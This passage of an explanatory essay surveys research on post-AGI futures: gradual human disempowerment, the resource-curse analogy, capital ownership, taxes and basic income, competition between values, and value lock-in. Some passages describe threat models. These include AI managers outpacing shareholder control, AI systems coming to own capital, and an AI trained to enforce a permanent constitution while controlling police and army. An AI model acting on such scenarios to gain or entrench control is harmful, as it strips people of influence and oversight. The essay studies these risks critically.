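The paper compares this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America. In some ways their art is flourishing more than ever, helped by modern tools, but they have little influence over the countries they live in.

Absolute disempowerment could follow if people had to compete with AI for scarce resources. Suppose households have an income of 60 and spend 20 of it on food, housing and energy. Their income then doubles to 120, but AI companies bid up the price of land and electricity until the same necessities cost seven times as much. Households would need 140, more than their whole income, though they might still have unlimited cheap entertainment. A government could prevent this by reserving enough land and energy for its citizens, but they would by then be a small part of the economy.

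### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025) make a similar argument about incentives in *The Intelligence Curse*. They think governments and companies look after ordinary people because those people make them money and can threaten their hold on power. A government that builds a school gets some of the cost back when the pupils grow up and pay taxes. If AI did the work, taxes would come from AI companies, and the school would bring in nothing.

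Some governments, which political scientists call rentier states, already live mainly on payments for a natural resource, usually oil. Countries rich in resources tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies, a pattern known as the resource curse. Oil provides about 75% of government revenue in Saudi Arabia and 30% in Norway. In the average rich country, taxes on all companies provided 11.5% in 2022. Drago and Laine suggest watching the share from company taxes for signs of the curse. It could rise long before most people lost their jobs, because a government can depend heavily on an industry that is a small part of the economy. By 1900, nitrate and iodine provided half of the Chilean government's revenue but only 14% of the country's output.

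The research doesn't show that resource wealth always harms people. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with a competent civil service, and now has a public fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Advocates often contrast it with the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has vast mineral wealth but extreme poverty. A commenter on *The Intelligence Curse* rightly objects that the two countries differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove that good institutions caused the different outcomes.

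Oman and Equatorial Guinea are a better comparison. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each was then ruled by a single autocrat for decades. Both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. From 1971 to 2010, deaths among young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog explain the difference by arguing that autocrats with oil money tend to share it when they face a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's ruler did.

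If they are right, rulers whose income doesn't depend on their citizens can neglect them but won't necessarily do so. Whether AI would be worse than oil then depends largely on what else restrains a ruler. Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and cheap drones to make revolt nearly hopeless, which would remove the motive that seems to have helped Omanis. Norway is more encouraging for established democracies, but it doesn't test the hardest case, because about 70% of its government's revenue comes from sources other than oil and it still needs people to run its hospitals and oil platforms. Every oil state has needed at least some of its people. Oil also runs out, so rulers have a reason to educate their citizens for what comes next.

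AI might be less of a curse than oil in other respects. An oil field keeps most of its value whatever its owner does, but AI companies have to keep spending to stay ahead of each other. Competition could also lower prices, passing much of the benefit to customers. Providing for people generously would take only a small share of a much larger output, as it would under rule by a small group.

But generosity would not give people back their influence. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* quotes Laine's best case, "a more unequal, unprecedentedly static, and much richer Norway", where everyone lives well but someone without a lot of capital has no chance of affecting the wider world.

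### Advice, votes and protest

Aligned AI could help people defend themselves. A citizen who can't read a 2,000-page bill could ask an AI how the bill would affect her and have it argue her case to officials. Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing AI delegates of this kind. They would help most where the problem comes from people not noticing what is happening.

AI advisers would help less with competition, because a director may understand where automation is leading and still automate because her rivals do. Governments have had good scientific advice about climate change for decades and have still acted too slowly. An adviser can also tell a worker how to bargain, but that doesn't give her bargaining power. AI might do more good by helping firms and governments negotiate agreements that reduce the competitive pressure on all of them.

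People might also fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include only the reactions that make matters worse. Lost jobs can also lead to strikes, political movements and new laws. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers struck in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union protects workers more than the United States does and the Chinese Communist Party can control how companies deploy AI.

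People may react before AI takes their jobs. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden change in society that people cause because they expect extremely capable AI. He compares it to a bank run, in which customers who fear a bank will fail withdraw their money and so make it fail.

He is probably right that a smooth, worldwide decline without serious conflict is unlikely. But he argues only that more futures are possible, not that they are better, and he accepts that the machine breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Countries taking different paths may not help much either. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries give up growth to protect people's influence, the most powerful economies may be those whose citizens have the least influence.

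The timing of resistance matters more than its size. An employer loses nothing when people whose work nobody needs go on strike, and protesters have little hope against a police force of machines. The early alarm that Jedlička describes could therefore be valuable, because people would act while employers and governments still needed them.

### Whether property would protect people

People who own enough assets can live on them even if nobody needs their work. Pensioners live on their savings, and many landed families stayed rich long after factories had replaced farms as the main source of wealth. If people owned the AI companies, they could live on the dividends.

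In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), Millidge draws the opposite lesson from the landowners. Before the Industrial Revolution, European aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics. Within 100 to 200 years they had lost their dominance, even in countries without a political revolution. The new fortunes came from factories and railways, which landowners understood less well than farming. They couldn't buy a share of everything, because many successful firms started with a small loan and grew by reinvesting their own profits. Shareholders also tend to have little control over managers, and would have less over AI managers faster and better informed than themselves.

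Millidge calculates that if existing owners lose 1% of the economy to newcomers in each round of investment, their share halves after 69 rounds. He thinks existing owners today probably keep less than half of their share each round, which would leave them with under 0.1% of the economy after ten rounds. They could still get richer. If the economy grew by 10% a round and they lost 1% of their share, their wealth would grow by about 9%. He thinks people might well live in unprecedented comfort while losing control of the economy, and might keep political power on Earth for longer than economic power.

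This calculation shows how quickly old owners can fall behind new ones, but so far the new owners have also been people. Capital leaves human hands only if AI systems own it or control it in practice. Millidge himself says companies have little reason to build AI that works for itself rather than for them, so a ban on AI owning property might prevent much of the loss. An aligned AI manager would also be less likely than a human one to ignore instructions, if those instructions came from the shareholders rather than a few executives.

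A commenter on *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, an online discussion of the essay, questions whether humans peacefully losing power would be bad. The commenter suggests that AI systems might deserve to inherit the future as human children do, and notes that few people now regret the decline of the aristocracy. But most of those who gained from that decline were people whose lives clearly mattered, and nobody yet knows whether AI systems have experiences or interests that would make them matter in the same way.

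The more immediate problem is that most people own very little. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and some 42% owned no stock in 2022, according to Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century*. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in their homes, but an ordinary house in Kansas City, for example, contributes nothing to an automated economy.

Trammell argues that wages limited this kind of inequality in the past. Extra hammers are of little use without extra workers to use them, so workers became more valuable as the rich bought more machines. Machines that need no workers would remove this limit. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. Trammell thinks the figure for income could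 reach about 0.95 if all income came from capital, compared with the highest on record, 0.63 for South Africa in 2014. It could then keep rising, because the rich save more and can invest in fast-growing private companies that are closed to most people.

Poor countries would be in a worse position. They have been catching up by giving modern equipment to workers who were producing little. If equipment could run without workers, each country's income would depend mainly on the capital it already had. People in poor countries also can't vote for a share of the profits made in rich ones, since a Kenyan, for example, has no vote in American elections.

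Property rights also need someone to enforce them. The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz suggested in 2018 that people might become too weak to keep theirs. Companies run by AI might be reluctant to undermine the law because they would want secure property for themselves, but a legal system can protect one group's property and not another's. European settlers in North America enforced contracts among themselves while they took Indigenous land.

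### Which remedies would last

*Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (Stiefenhofer, 2025) lists the usual proposals: a basic income for everyone, public or cooperative ownership of AI, and taxes on AI capital. The harder question is why a government would keep these policies if it got nearly all its money from AI companies and could police the country with machines.

A government would probably keep its taxes, because they bring in revenue, but it would have less reason to go on spending the money on people. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a "token tax", a surcharge on the use of AI models. At a rate of 10%, the government would collect ten cents for every dollar a customer spent on use. Each government would collect the tax on use in its own country, so countries without AI companies would benefit too. The researchers want governments to pass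 such taxes before they lose the incentive to, but a later government could still repeal the tax or spend the money on something else.

The token tax would also apply only to final customers, not businesses, and Irwin and colleagues consider only the period when people are still the main consumers. In the earlier example, a 10% tax on everything households bought would raise at most 12 out of an output of 1,000, while the same tax on the rest would raise 88. Trammell argues that a steeply progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality, and that it would have to be global. Each country could attract investment by staying out, so the tax would require international cooperation, which a race makes difficult.

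A basic income would be the easiest remedy to end, because a government would only have to stop paying, which would save it money. It could also threaten to withhold payments from its critics. Politicians who faced real elections would have a strong reason to keep such a popular payment, but a basic income would not help preserve those elections.

Shares in people's own names would be safer than a public fund. A fund would spread the gains just as widely, but whoever controlled the government could redirect it more easily. To take away people's shares, a government would have to confiscate property openly, and other shareholders might resist for fear of being next. The law would probably have to stop people selling their shares, or the poorest might soon have none.

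Unlike these measures, some laws could make people necessary again, for example by requiring human approval of important decisions or reserving certain jobs for people. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's role to be mostly stopgaps, since the more such rules cost, the harder companies and governments will try to get around them. But the rules would keep some people in a position to refuse illegal orders, as long as those people understood what they were approving. Someone who signed off 500 AI decisions a day would not understand them well enough.

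Whether a country could sustain such rules depends on how much they slowed its economic growth. If they reduced growth from 30% a year to 29%, its economy would be 14% smaller after twenty years than without them. If they reduced growth to 20%, it would be 80% smaller, and a government that feared its rivals would be unlikely to accept that unless those rivals adopted similar rules.

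## Whether good values survive competition between aligned AIs

A country that limits automation to protect its citizens may fall behind one that doesn't. In a July 2025 talk called "Can Goodness Compete?", Joe Carlsmith asked whether good values in general put the groups that hold them at a similar disadvantage, even when AI does what its operators intend. The most powerful group usually wins a competition, and power isn't the same as goodness. If groups can keep gaining power by giving up something good, the eventual winners may have given up nearly everything good.

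Carlsmith uses "goodness" to mean things like pleasure, beauty, leisure, concern for the weak and consciousness itself. He worries that if competition is fierce enough, consciousness could survive only where work requires it, because unconscious workers would be cheaper. Some demanding employers treat holiday in the same way, allowing only as much as their staff need to keep working.

He has little doubt that people will eventually be unable to compete as workers. But their values might still compete, because workers can serve someone else's values. When parents hire a guard for their children, for example, the guard's labour serves the parents' values. AI could similarly do all the work and earn resources for people to spend on whatever they care about.

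### Problems that agreement can and can't solve

Good values might do badly because AI is harder to direct toward them than toward other goals. For example, a company can count clicks more easily than it can measure whether its product makes anyone's life better. This difficulty is part of the safety tax, and better alignment research could reduce it.

Competition can also leave everyone worse off, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Groups racing to settle space, for example, might each waste huge amounts of energy trying to get there first. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that better technology will make agreements to avoid such waste easier to keep.

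He thinks the hardest problem is that some values may themselves be a handicap. He imagines "locusts", agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. On reaching a new galaxy, they might burn most of it to travel 1% faster to the next one. A group that wanted to build something there, even just paperclips, wouldn't do this. Two such groups could agree not to waste galaxies, but neither could make that agreement with locusts, because locusts want to burn the galaxy.

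### Copying a rival's strategy

The opposite view is the strategy-stealing assumption, that any group can copy the best strategy for gaining influence, so each group's share of influence stays about constant. The AI researcher Paul Christiano discussed it in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The name comes from the mathematics of games like noughts and crosses, in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a sure way to win, the first player could make any opening move and then use the same method. Both would win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have one.

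Suppose one AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips and another wants to fill it with happy people. Both need energy, factories and defences first. The second AI can therefore copy the first one's strategy until the end, when it uses its resources differently. If groups can always copy each other's strategies in this way, a group that starts with 60% of the world's influence should end with about 60%, whatever its values are.

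Carlsmith lists several ways good values could lose out in competition. Good people may refuse to lie or steal. The most effective strategy might involve suffering or tyranny, which they would want to avoid. They may have to protect fragile human bodies, or devote a lot of resources to ensuring that their successors share their values. Some bad ideas may spread more easily than good ones. People who stop to think about what they really want may find that others have already claimed most of space.

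Another difficulty is that an aligned AI may have to respect its users' mistakes. If they insist on a bad investment, it makes the investment, while an AI working for itself would not. Christiano answers that people could give broader instructions, such as to acquire resources and keep the users in control of them. That would help people who want to compete, but he worries that some will hand their resources to an AI that doesn't share their values.

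Carlsmith admits that his argument is a little unfair, because he can choose any competitor he likes. For any set of values, we can imagine a rival with an advantage, but this matters only if that rival comes to exist. Values like the locusts' could emerge without anyone deliberately creating them. People who start to enjoy growth for its own sake may grow slightly faster than others, so competition could gradually push values in that direction.

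Good values could also be an advantage. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that people who care about future generations may save more than people who care mainly about themselves, and so end up owning more. But a patient group could equally be saving for a selfish or misguided purpose.

### How a small handicap adds up

An example with invented numbers shows how much a small difference in growth could matter. Two groups start with equal resources, and each can earn 5% per period. One reinvests everything. The other spends a fifth of its earnings on its members' welfare, so it grows by 4%.

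| Periods | Slower group's resources (start = 1) | Faster group's resources (start = 1) | Slower group's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 51 | 132 | 28% |
| 300 | 129,000 | 2.3 million | 5% |

The slower group gets much richer but loses nearly all its influence. It could keep half by copying its rival, reinvesting everything for 300 periods and only then spending on welfare. Its members would have to go without that spending until then and trust their successors to start it as planned. If the rival never stopped growing, the group could never start spending without losing influence.

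But growth can't continue forever. If the reachable resources are 500 times what the groups start with, they will run out after about 137 periods, when the slower group has 21% of them. The damage therefore depends on how long the competition lasts as well as on the size of the handicap.

### Reasons to expect milder competition

The slower group keeps its 21% only if its rival can't take it by force. Defence might be easier than attack in space, because an attacker would have to send an enormous force across vast distances, while a defender could protect itself with a small part of its resources. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defence has the advantage at about 80%, and estimated that leaving locusts alone would lose only about 20% of the future's value.

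The claim that defence would be stronger than attack is a guess about weapons nobody has built. The most efficient structures in space might be large and easy to hit, and a small group might find a way to destroy everything within reach. Strong defences would also protect only what a group already owns. This would make it more important to claim unoccupied territory first, which would favour groups that hurry.

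The groups could instead agree early on fixed shares. In the illustration, an equal division of everything they could reach would protect the slower group completely. But a group that expects to end up with 95% has little reason to accept half. A deal would be easier before anyone knew who would grow faster, or if competing would be very wasteful. Suppose competing for 100 periods would destroy a fifth of all resources. The faster group would get 72% of what was left, or 58% of the original total, so it would gain from any deal that gave it more than 58%. The slower group could get up to 42%, instead of the 22% it would have after competing. Locusts might still refuse, since they don't regard consumption as waste.

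A more optimistic argument is that competition has produced much of what people value. Humans evolved through competition, and they cooperate, love their children and keep promises. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance* lists a talk by Beren Millidge titled "When does competition lead to recognisable values?". Millidge expects today's owners of capital to lose control of the economy. He thinks competition can produce goodness but doesn't always, and that values may also drift in strange directions without competition. He suggests that cooperation may be common among advanced beings, though it might not include humans.

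That last point is a serious limit, because people have mostly learned to cooperate with others of similar power and have treated weaker animals far worse. Competition between companies also serves only customers with money, which most people might lack.

Some of this disagreement is about how many competitors there are. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* summarises two talks from July 2025. Morgan MacInnes, presenting work with Allan Dafoe, argued that competition over technology can push states to protect their citizens less, and cited historical cases. Liam Patell replied with a model from evolutionary game theory in which citizens' welfare can survive under certain conditions, for example when only two states compete. Citizens might therefore fare better in a world with two superpowers than in one with twenty, but this result doesn't show that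 they would.

Even a world of locusts might have some value. They would need to be highly intelligent to build spaceships and defeat rivals, and consciousness might come with any mind that can reflect on itself, though nobody knows whether it does. Carlsmith compares such a world to nature, which some people find wonderful and others horrifying, but he thinks the chance that it would be very bad is too high to let competition run unchecked.

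### One authority or many powers

If agreement with locusts is impossible, someone would have to prevent them from arising or becoming strong. A single world authority could ban people from creating agents with such values, and limit how fast anyone settled space, reproduced or built weapons. This would also end races between states. Carlsmith thinks the best possible futures probably need a good deal of this kind of control, but he finds it frightening. He compares it to Cronus, who in Greek myth ate his children so that none could overthrow him.

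An authority might ban the wrong things, or become a tyranny. Past tyrannies have at least ended, because rulers died and their successors wanted something else. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill explains how AI could remove these limits on how long a tyranny lasts. A dominant power could write a constitution, train an AI to enforce it and give that AI control of the police and army. It would store copies of the AI in many places, so no accident could destroy it. It could also restart the original from time to time to check that newer versions still had the same goals. MacAskill compares this to bringing back the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

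Rulers could live much longer, and they could also design the next generation to approve of them, which would leave little need for surveillance or secret police. Well-meaning parents could have a similar effect if they all designed children who shared the moral views of the time. Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones replace them, and MacAskill thinks moral progress may work the same way. If it does, and each generation is designed to share the views of the last, nobody would be left to notice earlier generations' mistakes.

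People call this lock-in, though MacAskill prefers to talk about events with very long-lasting effects. He expects uncertainty about how good the long-term future will be to shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. That figure is his personal judgment, but the mechanisms don't depend on it.

A world with many powers would keep more options open, but it wouldn't guarantee that the future stays open. If one power adopted bad values, others could still do better, and people could compare the results. However, the powers would keep competing, which would put pressure on good values, and each could still make its own values permanent.

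The essay *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* criticises MacAskill's earlier proposal to centralise enough power to halt change for a while and limit competition between values. It objects that even a power that ruled Earth for a very long time would face competition from aliens in about a billion years, and might lose if a lack of competition had made it weak. Carlsmith thinks we may well have no alien neighbours, but agrees that a civilisation that had restrained itself would be in trouble if it met locusts from elsewhere.

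Several powers could also agree to ban only a few especially dangerous things and otherwise leave each other alone. They might train the AI in their armies and police forces to obey the treaty, provided each could verify what the others' systems had learned to do. The treaty could have an end date, so that a mistake in it wouldn't last forever. But stopping locusts everywhere requires the ability to watch and overpower anyone, and whoever has that ability could use it for other purposes. Carlsmith concludes that the world needs the right mix of control and freedom, but he leaves open who would choose the mix.

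### How good a good outcome has to be

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue in *No Easy Eutopia* that humanity could avoid all these dangers and still miss most of the value open to it. Their example is a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live happy, free and peaceful lives on a restored Earth and beyond.

They measure a future against the best one humanity could realistically reach, which they define as better than 99.99% of the possibilities. That future is worth 100%, extinction is worth 0%, and a future exactly as good as a coin toss between the two is worth 50%. They call a future "near-best" if it is worth at least 90%, and "mostly great" if it is worth at least 50%.

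Their utopia could fall short without its inhabitants noticing. It might mistreat digital minds, which could greatly outnumber people. It might be far too small, if more happy lives make the world better and there are billions of galaxies to fill. Its people might aim for pleasure when what matters is knowledge and friendship, or the reverse. Slave-owning societies often didn't recognise slavery as a great wrong, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think later generations could be making mistakes just as serious.

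One such mistake could remove most of the future's value if that value is the product of several factors, not their sum. Suppose there are five factors, each scored from 0 to 1. A future that scores 0.8 on all of them is worth 0.33, but lowering one score to 0.1 reduces this to 0.04. If the five scores were drawn at random, as Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine, the average future would be worth about 0.03 and the best one in a thousand about 0.48. Only about 1.5% of futures would be worth at least half that much.

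The model assumes that the factors are independent, but a society wise enough to treat digital minds well might get other things right too. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that the model doesn't allow for futures worse than extinction, such as one full of suffering. The essay also notes that with hundreds of factors, the average future would be worth almost nothing compared with the best. It infers that improving the future could matter astronomically more than surviving, but this result could equally be a reason to distrust the model.

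Much also depends on which moral view is right. If value keeps rising in proportion to the resources people use well, a perfect society confined to the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of the possible value, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Someone who thinks a few billion good lives are nearly as valuable as any larger number would disagree. Moorhouse and MacAskill find most such views demanding in other ways, for example because a small amount of suffering could cancel much of the good.

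They accept that their scale, if it is right, implies we should prefer a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction to the certainty of many futures that seem wonderful. Most people would refuse that gamble, which is some evidence that they don't value the future this way. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns against thinking that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best must be bleak. It could be a world like ours with all the harm and pain removed.

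### Bargaining between moral views

Humanity could still reach a small target if enough people aimed for it. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most people will come to agree on what is best, even with superintelligent advisers. People agree today on health and wealth largely because these help with almost any goal. Once everyone has them, people who value pleasure and people who value achievement will want very different things. If there is a moral truth, it may be so strange that people who learn it won't want to act on it. If there isn't one, there is little reason to expect everyone to reach the same conclusions after reflection.

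Greater wealth may not make people much more generous either. Forethought estimates that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which might earn $800 billion a year, and that they give away about $50 billion each year, or 6% of that income.

Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in bargaining between groups that want different things. For example, a majority could keep the Milky Way for a common-sense utopia, while a minority that wants as much happiness as possible, no matter where, gets every other galaxy. A group that values happiness and a group that values wisdom could also share resources by creating beings who are both very happy and very wise. Such deals would make unequal growth matter less, because a group with 5% of resources might still get most of what it wanted if its rivals cared about different things.

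Bargaining works less well between groups that always want more of everything. If each wants to fill every galaxy with something different, one group's gain is the other's loss. Threats are another problem. A group that cares about animals could pay others to treat animals well, but another group could threaten to torture animals unless paid. If groups carried out even a few such threats, the harm could outweigh much of the good. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they haven't studied threats closely, which leaves a large gap in a plan that depends on bargaining.

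Bargaining also requires that people with many different moral views have some power. A small ruling group might not include anyone with the right view, and a majority could ban whatever a minority valued most. This is a reason to prefer many powers to a single authority, although having more powers also means more parties could make threats.

MacAskill used to think that the future, if humanity survives, would on average be worth less than 1% of what it could be. These arguments raised his estimate to between 5% and 10%. That is why he and Moorhouse think improving the future may matter more than ensuring survival. For example, if humanity has an 80% chance of survival and surviving futures are worth 10% on average, the expected value is 8%. Removing all risk of extinction would raise it to 10%, but doubling the quality of surviving futures would raise it to 16%. However, this doesn't show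 that anyone knows how to double the quality, and people with very different values can share the goal of preventing extinction.

### The search for a stable arrangement

Since July 2025, researchers in computer science, economics, politics and philosophy have held workshops on what a good society could look like after artificial general intelligence. The announcement of the first, *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, asked which good arrangements, "if any", would be stable.

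According to *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, the speaker Richard Ngo expects future beings to differ enormously in power, and hopes the strong might treat the weak as parents treat children. Parents usually love their children, though, and someone would have to ensure that powerful AI felt something similar. Another speaker, Jacob Steinhardt, proposed training future AI on large collections of examples of good behaviour. A third, Beatrice Erkers, described one future in which countries agree to build AI only as a tool, without goals of its own, and another in which many groups develop technology separately. The first would need a kind of agreement that states have not yet managed to make, and the second would leave competition in place.

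David Duvenaud, one of the organisers, was not convinced by any of them and said afterwards that nobody had yet proposed "any especially plausible trajectory in which human interests are respected post-AGI". His comment was not a joint conclusion of the workshop, and he may have been harder to persuade than most because he had already co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*. Even MacAskill, who is more hopeful about bargaining, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had "no clue" what the good society would look like.

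A second workshop followed in San Diego in December 2025 and a third in Berkeley in May 2026. The announcement of the third, *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, still included the questions of what good stable states we might hope to reach and how political systems could adapt when they no longer need people. The field is young, and Duvenaud said its thinking was undeveloped, so the lack of an answer is only weak evidence that there isn't one. He worried that the first workshop would give outsiders the impression that experts were calmly handling the problem.
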